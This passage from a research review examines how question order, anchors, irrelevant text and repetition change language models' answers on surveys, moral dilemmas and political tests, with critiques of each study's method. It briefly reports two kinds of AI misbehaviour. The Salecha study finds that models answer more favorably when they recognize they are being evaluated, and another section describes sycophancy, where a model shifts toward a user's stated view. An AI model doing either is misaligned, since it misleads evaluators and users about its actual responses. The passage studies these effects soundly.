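Exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders and $q$ is exactly zero.

Such a process can closely match the real order effect in the poll. With $u = 0.50$ for Clinton, $v = 0.68$ for Gore and $r = 0.4$, Gore's rating in second position is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68% = 60.8%, and Clinton's is 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50% = 57.2%. Both are within a point of Gallup's figures. The probability of disagreement is 0.6 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68) = 0.30 in either order.

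The true figure was about 0.22, which the imitation can match with a small change. If half of the respondents are trusting (76% say "yes" to Clinton and 93% to Gore when asked first) and the other half are suspicious (24% and 43%), with the same habit of repetition in both groups, the average ratings and the shifts stay the same and the rate of disagreement falls to 0.22 in both orders. Kang shows more generally that if each group satisfies the equality, so does any mixture of the groups, provided the mixture is the same in both orders.

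By the same algebra, a habit of giving the opposite answer would also pass the test if it were equally strong in both orders. The test does detect some uneven habits. For example, if respondents repeated a "yes" with probability 0.6 and a "no" with probability 0.2, $q$ would be about 0.07 for the same two politicians.

The equality alone does not exclude simple repetition in people, but other evidence counts against it. A repetition rule that satisfies the equality also predicts larger shifts for pairs whose first-position ratings lie further apart. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the predicted and actual effects.

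### An audit of one small model

Kang then applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters. Of the 18 pairs of questions, ten came from historical surveys, including the pair about Clinton and Gore. Three were copies with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized the original. The last five were new, and most concerned short stories.

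Kang asked the model question A and read the probabilities of the two possible answers. Kang then split the conversation in two, wrote one answer into each branch as the model's own turn, and asked question B in both. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer in that branch gives the probability of each pair of answers. The same steps with B first give the probabilities for the other order. Asking A and B in separate calls and multiplying the results would not work, because it assumes that neither answer influences the other.

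For the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model answered A or B, and Kang averaged the results over both assignments of letters to options. For the new pairs, the model answered "Yes" or "No".

The main obstacle was saturation. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer with more than 99% probability at most of the points Kang measured. Asking the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs with a definite year were still saturated.

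The equality is hard to interpret under these conditions. If 22% of people in a human population give different answers to the two questions, that figure can change slightly when the order changes. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its two answers tend to differ either always or never, so one reversed answer can move $q$ from 0 to 1. On a pair of questions from 1979, $q$ was −0.01 under the plain instruction and −1.00 when the model played an American respondent. The second value means the two answers never differed in one order and always differed in the other.

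Passing the test was no more informative than failing it. On another pair of questions, the model always answered "no" to both in one order. In the other order, it answered "yes" to both with probability 0.39 and "no" to both otherwise. Its answers to the two questions always matched, so $q$ was zero, even though reversing the order changed the rate of "yes" on each question by 39 percentage points.

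Kang counted a pair as passing if $q$ was within 0.02 of zero, and 5 of the 18 pairs passed. But swapping the letters changed the result for 4 of the 13 pairs that used them. For Clinton and Gore, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither result. The order-sensitivity score for this pair was 0.74, about five times the score in the Gallup poll.

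Another pair of questions asked whether only a few or many white people dislike black people, and whether only a few or many black people dislike white people. When "A few" was option A, question order had almost no effect, and the score was 0.01. When "Many" was option A, the score was 0.82. The equality held in both cases. An experimenter who used only the first assignment of options would have reported that question order didn't matter.

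In a simpler example from the new pairs, two equally qualified people apply for a job, one with a two-year gap in employment and the other with five job changes in six years. The model was 56 points less likely to advance the candidate with the job changes after answering the question about the candidate with the gap, while its answer about the candidate with the gap was the same in both orders. The model seems to have been comparing the candidates, but Kang did not swap "Yes" and "No" in these pairs, so a reluctance to give the same word twice could also explain the result.

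Kang presents the work as a pilot and draws a limited conclusion from it. The pilot shows that question order can reverse this model's answers, and that an experiment can pass every technical check even when the answers are too certain for the equality to mean much. It can't show how common question-order effects are in language models, or whether models resemble people in this respect. Armstrong cites Kang for the claim that researchers have measured such effects "at scale", which overstates a study of 18 pairs and one model.

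The choice of model is another reason for caution, because the large differences that Kang found between the plain instruction and the role of a survey respondent may be unusual. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the model whose answers switched from mostly moving apart to mostly moving together when Armstrong changed the instructions. Armstrong compared the internal workings of six models under the two sets of instructions, and the influence of the first answer reversed only in this one.

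### Personality questions in three orders

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers more models but a different kind of question. The models took a 120-item personality test with all earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. They rated statements such as "Love to daydream" by choosing one of five options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The test measures five traits, including openness and agreeableness, but doesn't cover moral or political positions.

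The researchers compared a random order of the items, one grouped by trait, and one that rotated through the traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had similar profiles in all three, much as earlier research had found for people. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped. Grouping puts similar statements next to each other, where an early answer has the most opportunity to influence later ones. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so this difference between developers may not hold for current models.

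Sandhan and colleagues also replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with the neutral option, (c). Without this change, the models chose (c) for only two or three of the 120 items. With it, the two GPT models chose (c) for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for all 120. The researchers infer that Gemini and Llama relied entirely on the history, while the GPT models also drew on a personality of their own. A simpler explanation is that the models continued a pattern of identical letters, regardless of the statements' content. The experiment did not vary the letter separately from its meaning.

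Keeping the history did make the answers more stable in other ways. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three versions for 45% of the items when each item was presented alone, and for 91% when it could see its earlier answers. But its personality profile also moved far from the one it had shown when the items came separately. Agreement across repeated questionnaires can therefore come from the model following its earlier answers rather than from a stable opinion. When the researchers reworded the instructions instead, keeping the history lowered agreement from 53% to 33%.

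### Many questions in one prompt

A researcher can also put a list of questions into a single prompt and ask for all the answers at once. Unlike in a conversation, the model then has the full list in its context when it answers the first question. A later question can therefore influence an earlier answer, whereas the first question about Clinton or Gore was answered before the other was asked.

A model can also infer a survey's purpose from the list of questions. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of personality questions per prompt. As the number rose, GPT-4's answers moved toward the socially desirable end of each trait. All the models tested showed this bias, and it was stronger in larger and newer ones. Given only five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell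 with over 90% accuracy that the questions belonged to a personality survey.

Salecha and colleagues suggest that the models present themselves more favorably when the questions make it clear they are being evaluated. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't exclude others. A longer list also contains more of the model's own answers, and if the first few are flattering, the later ones may follow them. Comparing answers from the full list with answers to the same questions asked in separate calls would reveal either problem. Varying the order alone would not, since every version of a 20-item list is equally recognizable as a test.

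The influence between answers is useful for some purposes. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to predict how particular people had answered four large social surveys, given each person's background and some of their other answers. Grouping related questions in one prompt, with the easier ones first, improved accuracy over asking one question per prompt in 46 of 48 comparisons. For instance, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given one known answer per question, grouping raised its accuracy on the World Values Survey from 50.6% to 54.3%.

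Part of this gain comes from the reference answers that the questions in a group shared, since each prediction could draw on more information about the person. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the questions and references together, which suggests that order also contributed, but this test doesn't separate the order of the questions from the order of the references.

That work also has the opposite aim from an opinion audit. Li and colleagues want an answer about the importance of religion to inform the next answer about same-sex marriage, because the two views are correlated in real people and there is a true answer to check against. An audit asks what the model itself would say about same-sex marriage, and there is no true answer to check that against. An earlier answer about religion may lead the model to respond as a religious or secular person would, and the researcher would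 record the result as the model's own position.

### Moral dilemmas and political questions

People's moral judgments also depend on the order of the cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral scenarios influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. The best-known scenarios involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Someone who has just condemned the push may hesitate to approve of pulling the lever, since both sacrifice one person to save five.

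A model could show the same effect if its verdict on the footbridge stayed in the context, but two recent studies of moral judgment in models varied order within a single question instead. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked which of two situations was morally worse and presented each pair in both orders, which controls for option order. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) used several versions of the trolley and footbridge problems, including one that asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". That changes the order of the answer words but does not show how a verdict on one dilemma affects the next.

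Armstrong's results make it risky to guess the direction of the order effect. A model that has answered "no" to the push might also answer "no" to the lever for consistency, or "yes" because the lever seems mild by comparison.

Kang's pilot includes one pair of political questions of the kind a pollster would use, about affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. Reversing their order moved the answers by less than one percentage point. But the model was saturated on this pair, so the small change is weak evidence of a firm political position.

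## Anchors and irrelevant text before the question

A prompt can also contain material unrelated to the question, such as a stray number or a story about somebody's breakfast. The number may act as an anchor, but irrelevant text can change an answer even without a number. For moral and political questions, there is much more evidence about irrelevant text without numbers than about anchors.

### The anchoring experiment and its index

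The standard experiment shows one group a high number and another group a low number, then asks both the same question. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' median answers, divided by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36.

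The same calculation works for an opinion on an agreement scale. Suppose a model rates its agreement with stricter gun laws from 0 to 100, and its median rating is 62 when the number 20 appears before the question and 74 when the number 80 does. The index is (74 − 62)/(80 − 20) = 0.2. If the median rating without any number is 72, the low anchor lowered it by 10 and the high anchor raised it by only 2. The index doesn't reflect this difference, so it helps to ask the question without an anchor as well. The index can also miss an effect if a model answers 75 in most calls, because the median stays at 75 even if the other answers move.

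### Forecasts with a hint

Lou and Sun (2024) ran an early test of anchoring in language models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 62 questions from a game in which people predict things like share prices, the weather and the number of upvotes a post will get. Each question had three versions. The first contained one hint, such as last Sunday's temperature in Ottawa (68°F). The other two added a low or high second hint, such as another player's prediction of 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each version 30 times.

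On most questions, the answers moved toward the second hint. GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions. The effect was strongest on the 12 questions where the hint was another player's prediction. On one of these, the two predictions were 16 apart and GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 apart.

Lou and Sun then tried several remedies on these 12 questions, telling the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, reflect on their answer, or ignore the prediction. None made a reliable difference. On the question just mentioned, GPT-4o's answers were still 15.6 apart when it was told to ignore the prediction.

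Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only on the eight questions where one prediction was above the answer it gave without a prediction and the other was below. On another question, its answer rose from about 235,000 with no prediction to about 454,000 with both. The model was probably balancing the two predictions rather than ignoring them.

All three models are now old, but testing newer ones wouldn't change the fact that the hints were informative. Anyone forecasting a temperature has some reason to consider another person's forecast, and nobody can say exactly how far the answer should have moved. Moving almost all the way to a stranger's prediction seems too far, but a smaller move might be good forecasting.

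### A slot machine, a poll and a user

A prompt about gun laws might mention that a slot machine stopped on 80, that 80% of people in a poll supported stricter laws, or that the user would rate their own support at 80. A model might give a higher rating after any of these sentences, but for different reasons.

The slot machine's number is arbitrary, so it gives no reason to change the answer. Only this version tests anchoring in the strict sense.

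The poll is an informative cue, and a model's answer about how popular stricter gun laws are should depend heavily on it. The majority's view is a weaker reason, though not an absurd one, for the model to change its answer about whether it supports those laws.

The user's rating is information about the user, and a model that shifts its answer toward that rating may be agreeing to please them. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is a different fault from anchoring and needs a different remedy.

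An experimenter can separate these influences by using the same high and low numbers in all three sentences. If the index is 0.05 for the slot machine and 0.30 for the poll, most of the poll's effect comes from what the number means. An experimenter who tested only the poll would have attributed the whole effect to anchoring.

### Newer tests and a sentence for shoplifting

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) came closer to this separation in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They tested 11 models with two procedures. For 60 questions, the model first said whether a quantity was higher or lower than an anchor (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords), then estimated it. For another 40 questions, the prompt began with an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked for a quantity such as the weight of a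 pelican.

The comparison question gives the model some information, because asking whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords suggests that 2,500 is a plausible number. The model's reply of "higher" or "lower" also stays in the conversation, so part of the result could be a question-order effect.

With the comparison question, the average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for the very small Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4o scored 0.34. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people. Irrelevant numbers generally had less effect. GPT-4o showed a clear effect on 37% of the comparison questions but on 13% of the questions with an irrelevant number. For Qwen3-235B with reasoning, the corresponding figures were 33% and 5%.

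The two percentages for each model are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured the effect of irrelevant numbers differently. They averaged the relative difference between answers with and without the number, counting movement away from the number as well as toward it. They did not subtract the difference that appears when the same question is asked twice, so the measure also includes ordinary variation between calls. It probably overstates the effect in small models, whose answers tend to vary more. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference was 62%.

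In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong and follow one when it is unsure but right. Saturation would lead us to expect this. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examined the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. Most of the shifts were toward the anchor, although their size varied considerably between models.

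These studies mainly concern quantities or prices. The closest test of a moral judgment is in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers described a shoplifting case to Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities for fixed options instead of text. The prompt mentioned the sum of two dice before the case. Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, 500 times for each possible sum.

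The average sentence was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9. The difference of 0.30 months gives an index of 0.05. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired this one, the average sentences were 5.28 and 7.81 months, which gives an index of 0.42.

Jev's shift is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about an eighth as large as the human one. The average sentence also fell slightly between sums of 2 and 4 before it began to rise. The test covers one case and one unusual model. The number of months is an average over the options' probabilities, and the developer warns that this average is not a precise estimate.

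Anchoring in language models is therefore well established for estimates of quantity, and there is one small result for a sentencing decision. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether an arbitrary number changes a model's agreement with a moral or political statement. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates an "anchoring bias" close to zero for topics including abortion and climate change, but this is a parameter in a model of how opinions develop and is not comparable with the anchoring index.

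Until someone runs the direct test, it would be sensible to keep unnecessary numbers out of prompts that ask for a rating. The 70 in "answer with a number, for example 70" could act as an anchor.

### Emotional stories before a moral choice

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that irrelevant text can change moral answers. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images that psychologists had already rated for emotional tone, with each set split evenly among positive, neutral and negative. In one positive text, you enjoy a quiet Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party, and in a negative one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve at a train station. The researchers removed the most extreme material, such as a death in the family, because it might really excuse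 someone from a duty.

They put the texts before questions from three existing test sets. In MoralChoice, the model reads about a situation and chooses which of two actions it would take. One action is obviously better in the 687 clear cases, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, but neither is in the 680 ambiguous cases. The second set is 500 questions from Norm Bank about whether an everyday action is wrong, and the third is 250 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault.

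The models were Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. For MoralChoice, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers and averaged over both option orders. For the clear cases, the table shows the average probability of the action that follows the moral rule.

| Model | No text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
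| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The largest change was in Llama, which became much less likely to choose the moral action after a negative text. Shaw and colleagues describe the fall as over 30%. The table shows a fall of 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. GPT-4.1's fall was statistically significant but only about one percentage point, though saturation may have hidden a stronger influence.

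### What the neutral stories add

Negative texts made Llama behave about 30 points worse, but neutral texts also lowered the figure by 20.5 points, and positive ones by 21.5. About two-thirds of the fall therefore occurred with any story, and only the 9.2-point difference between neutral and negative texts can come from the negative content. If the experiment had included only negative texts, the unpleasant experience would have seemed to cause the whole fall.

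Qwen shows the opposite pattern. Compared with no story, a neutral story raised its figure slightly and a negative one lowered it by almost 12 points. Here the negative content seems responsible for the drop.

Llama's fall after a neutral story may come mostly from choosing by option letter rather than from a change in moral judgment. Because the researchers averaged over both option orders, a model that always picked A would score 50%. If a story made Llama choose by letter alone in 44% of cases and changed nothing else, its average would fall from 96% to about 76%. The averaged figures cannot confirm this explanation, but two other results fit it. In the ambiguous cases, Llama also moved closer to 50%, from 56.1% with no story to 52.3% with a neutral one. On Norm Bank, where the answers were phrases instead of letters, a neutral story raised Llama's rate of "It's wrong" by only one point.

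The three small models showed a fairly clear emotional pattern on Norm Bank. Qwen answered "It's wrong" 12% of the time with no story, 17% with a neutral story and 33% with a negative one. Gemma's rate was 33% with no story, 35% with a neutral story and 50% with a negative one.

GPT-4.1 did not follow this pattern, but its answers still changed. It called actions wrong in 29% of cases with no story, 32% with a positive story, 35% with a neutral story and 33% with a negative story. The neutral stories had the largest effect, so emotional tone can't explain the change.

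The forum posts gave less consistent results. Negative stories made the models somewhat more likely to blame everyone involved, and that verdict rose from 0% to 7% in Gemma. But they also made Qwen much less likely to decide that the post's writer was at fault. That verdict fell from 49% with no story to 22% with a neutral one and 12% with a negative one. This 36-point shift toward leniency is larger than the change in the headline result. None of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed significantly when a story was added.

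Images had similar but weaker effects. The researchers tested them only on MoralChoice, with Gemma and a version of Qwen that accepts images. Negative images lowered the share of moral choices by at most about one point compared with no image.

Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context helped some but not others. With this instruction, Qwen's drop after a negative story shrank from 11.9 points to 1.8, while Llama's grew slightly to 31.1. Reasoning also reduced Qwen's drop, from 7.4 points to 1.2 in a smaller test of 50 clear cases.

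Qwen's written reasoning suggests another explanation. In one case it included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood after the earlier experience, and that this might influence the decision. The stories are about "you", and the question is about what "you" would do, so a model could treat the task as predicting the behavior of a character who has just had a bad day. The story would then be relevant, and the answer would not be the model's own moral position.

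Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which smells or noise changed how people behaved. This comparison needs some caution because, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes, researchers still debate how large and reliable some effects of incidental emotion on moral judgment are.

### The politics of a sink

D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on the Political Compass Test. They inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each proposition. Six articles were about everyday objects, six about kinds of music and six about recent American presidents. The models answered in their own words, and a second model converted each answer into one of the test's four options. These conversions matched a human reader's on 91% of a sample of 200 answers.

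For every paragraph, the researchers combined ten ways of asking the question with four instructions that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores on each axis. Their main results come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed, because the ordinary version took no clear position in about 35% of its answers. When the ordinary version did take a position, the two versions chose the same one of the four answers only 68% of the time, so the results may not apply to the ordinary model.

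The table shows how far some of the paragraphs shifted the modified Llama's scores. Positive numbers are shifts to the economic right or toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. The figures for the objects are averages of the six published shifts.

| Paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (average) | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Classical music | +1.01 | +0.79 |
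| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |

A shift of about one point on the scale from −10 to +10 is roughly the distance the test's website put between Trump and Joe Biden on the economic axis in 2020. On that axis, the paragraphs about a table, a bottle, a cup and a plate each had a statistically significant effect. On the social axis, only the paragraph about a sink did.

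Mistral-7B did not show the same effect. None of the object paragraphs changed its scores significantly, with or without its tendency to refuse. Some of the music paragraphs did, and the reggae paragraph moved them about 1.3 points to the economic left. Irrelevant text therefore does not always move models to the right.

D'Avenia and Basile compared every paragraph with no paragraph and did not include a neutral text, but the object paragraphs can serve as one. All six moved the modified Llama in the same direction on both axes, so the cause is more likely to be the presence of a paragraph than anything about tables or sinks. Compared with the object paragraphs, the classical music paragraph had almost no economic effect. Clinton's paragraph, which left the model unchanged when compared with no paragraph, moved it about one point to the left in this comparison, and Trump's paragraph still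 moved it more than four points to the right.

The object paragraphs may shift a model's score by making its answers less consistent, rather than by changing its political views. Debevc and colleagues' analysis of the test implies that less consistent answers bring a score closer to the centre. A model that starts on the libertarian left, as most of those they tested did, would then seem to move right and toward the authoritarian end.

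The paragraphs about presidents probably worked differently. After reading about Trump, the model sometimes answered in his voice, with phrases like "Folks, let me tell you, I'm a big league guy". It occasionally spoke as an object too, for example declining to judge the morality of sex outside marriage because it was a sink. When the model is impersonating Trump, a five-point shift mostly reflects what it associates with him and is poor evidence that a short biography persuaded it.

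## Repeating the same statement

A repeated statement usually bears on the question, unlike an unrelated number or paragraph, so the first copy may reasonably change the answer. The effect of repetition is any further change that additional copies cause. Most experiments on repetition use statements of fact, and the few that use moral choices vary something other than the number of copies.

### Telling illusory truth from mere exposure

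Psychologists usually explain the illusory truth effect by fluency, meaning that people read a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign that it is true. But truth ratings might also rise as part of the broader mere exposure effect, and an experiment that measures only truth ratings can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can distinguish an illusory truth effect from mere exposure by also asking the model to rate other attributes of the statement, such as its importance, interest, and sentiment (how cheerful or sad it is). The result counts as an illusory truth effect if only the truth ratings rise, and as mere exposure if all the ratings rise. Both names describe a pattern in the model's ratings and do not imply that anything feels familiar to it.

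Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues were the first to run this comparison on a model, in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", and tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer in use. Each participant rated 32 statements, each on one of the four attributes, and then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Because the model kept nothing from the first call, the second prompt began with a list of the earlier ratings, in the form "Earlier you rated the interest of" followed by the statement.

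Earlier exposure to a mid-scale statement raised its truth rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, by 0.26 in people and by 0.54 in the model. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise significantly in either. Both people and the model therefore showed an illusory truth effect by the usual criterion. In both, truth ratings rose less for statements that had seemed true from the start.

The effect disappeared when both rounds asked about the same attribute, for example truth both times. Earlier research had found the same in people. The explanation for the model may be simpler, because the second prompt contained its first truth rating and it could copy the number. The similarity between the model and people was also limited. For "Spiders have exactly six legs", the model's average truth rating was 6.0, the maximum, while people's was 2.0.

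### Five feeds of four posts

Griffin and colleagues showed each statement only once before the final rating. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used the same 100 statements but showed one of them five times. They were interested in social media simulations, where researchers use language models in place of human users and need to know whether the models share human biases.

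The model plays a user of Twitter/X. It receives five feeds one after another, each with four posts. It decides whether to reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. One post appears in every feed, at a random position, and the other 15 appear once each. Then, in the same conversation, the model rates four statements from 1 to 7 on one of the four attributes. One statement is the repeated post, and the other three are new to the conversation.

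For every statement and attribute, the researchers ran this three times with each of ten sets of surrounding posts. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, and GPT-5-nano at its fixed temperature of 1. They collected 336,000 ratings in total.

To describe the shift, they fitted a straight line for each model and attribute:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r - 4) \times \text{tilt}.$$

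Here $r$ is a statement's average rating when it was new, and $r'$ is its average when it was the repeated post. The offset is the shift for a statement that started at 4, the middle of the scale. The tilt is how the shift changes with the starting rating.

For Gemma's truth ratings at temperature 1, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365. A statement that Gemma rated 2 ("probably false") when it was new would get 2 + 0.868 + (−2) × (−0.365) ≈ 3.6 after five appearances, which is close to "uncertain". A statement first rated 6 would get 6 + 0.868 + 2 × (−0.365) ≈ 6.1. So repetition greatly raised Gemma's ratings of implausible statements and hardly changed its ratings of plausible ones. Leaving out the statements that started above 6 barely changed the estimates, which suggests that the scale's limit of 7 is not the main reason for the small rise at the top.

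### Four models, four patterns

The table shows the average difference between repeated and new statements, estimated over both temperatures where the researchers tested two.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

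All these differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama shows a small truth effect, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano shows no effect on truth and gave somewhat lower interest ratings to repeated statements.

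It is fairly clear that repetition raised the truth ratings of two models by about a point on a seven-point scale and had little or no effect on the other two. It is less clear whether the names for these patterns fit. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, whereas in the human data only truth ratings rose. Gemma does meet a weaker test, which requires only that truth ratings rise more than the others.

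Even that result depends on where the ratings started. According to the fitted lines at temperature 1, a statement that started at 4 rose by 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance. At temperature 0.1, it rose by 0.92 and 0.82. The gap in the table is larger because Gemma rated new statements higher for importance than for truth, and statements that start higher rise less. If Gemma had initially rated the 100 statements as equally true and important, the case for a truth-specific effect would have been much weaker.

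All four scales also had their positive end at 7. A model that gives higher numbers after seeing a statement several times would produce Qwen's pattern without rating anything as truer or more important. Reversing the scale in half of the runs, so that 7 meant "definitely false", would have shown whether this was happening. Researchers need to take the same precaution with the order of answer options.

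### The feed around the post

Repetition, attribute and model together explained only 6.4% of the variance in the ratings. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, as expected from a list that includes both "Most American homes have a fridge" and "Trains dream of being planes". Differences between runs with different surrounding posts explained another 25.3%, so the other posts in the feed affected a rating about as much as the statement itself did.

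The experiment can't show what about the feeds mattered. It could be the topics of the other posts, the share of them that were absurd, or the model's replies to them. Because the feed had an influence, an experimenter who tested a statement with only one feed could easily mistake that influence for an effect of repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues avoided this by using ten feeds per statement.

They also report that the models answered almost identically in the three repeat runs, even at temperature 1. Their evidence is that the variance between runs was close to zero. But that would also be true if each answer varied randomly and independently, since random variation doesn't make one whole run higher than another. Counting how often the same prompt got the same rating would show whether the answers were nearly identical, and it would also provide the re-ask baseline.

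### What else could raise the rating

The main limitation is that the experiment compares five appearances with none, so Gemma's extra point could come entirely from the first appearance. Separating the effect of repetition from the effect of a single appearance requires a condition in which the statement appears once.

The model also reacted to the post before rating it. In one published sample conversation, the repeated post is about women who see more colors than other people. The model ignores it in the first three feeds, reshares it in the fourth and fifth, and then rates it 5, "possibly true". When it gives that rating, its two decisions to reshare the post are already in the context. Armstrong's experiments with pairs of questions showed that a single earlier answer can change a later one considerably, so some of the rise could be a question-order effect.

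A model's reactions to posts could also lower its ratings. In the same conversation, the model replies to a post that calls the orange-tufted spiderhunter a fish by pointing out that it is a bird. If it had corrected a repeated post this way, the correction would have been in its context when it rated the statement. This might explain why GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't rise, if it corrects false posts more often than the other models do. The published averages do not separate the posts that a model reshared from those it corrected or ignored.

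Finally, these results don't show how a large current model would respond. The three open models have between four and eight billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest of its family. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because simulations with many users need fast ones. They dropped three others after a pilot, including a reasoning model whose answers exceeded the length limit.

### One copy, two copies, ten copies

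An earlier experiment did vary the number of copies. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) gave four models 1,000 trivia questions and kept those each model answered correctly. They then put a false sentence before the question. For the question of who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it was "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey". The sentence appeared once, twice, five times or ten times. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

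| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| Unrelated sentence, once | 95.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 73.4% |
| False sentence, once | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| False sentence, twice | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| False sentence, 5 times | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| False sentence, 10 times | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

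The first row is a baseline for repeated questioning, because the models had already answered all these questions correctly once. Llama-2 got 17% of them wrong when asked again with nothing added, so part of its apparent loss is ordinary inconsistency. The second row is a neutral control, which the studies of irrelevant text often lacked. One unrelated sentence lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points, and one false sentence lowered it by 6.6.

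For three of the models, the first copy had the largest effect. Mistral lost 48 points after one copy and another 23 after four more, so about two-thirds of the effect of five copies came from the first. GPT-4o lost only 7 points after the first copy but another 16 after the second, and about three-quarters of the effect of five copies came from the copies after the first. Comparing only five copies with none would not have revealed this difference.

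Accuracy leveled off quickly after the second copy in every model, and going from five copies to ten lowered it by between 1.4 and 2.4 points. As the number of copies grew, the models also assigned higher probabilities to the words in their wrong answers, which suggests greater certainty. Fastowski and Kasneci infer that the false sentence gradually replaced the model's original answer, but their accuracy figures count every wrong answer, not just the one the sentence suggested.

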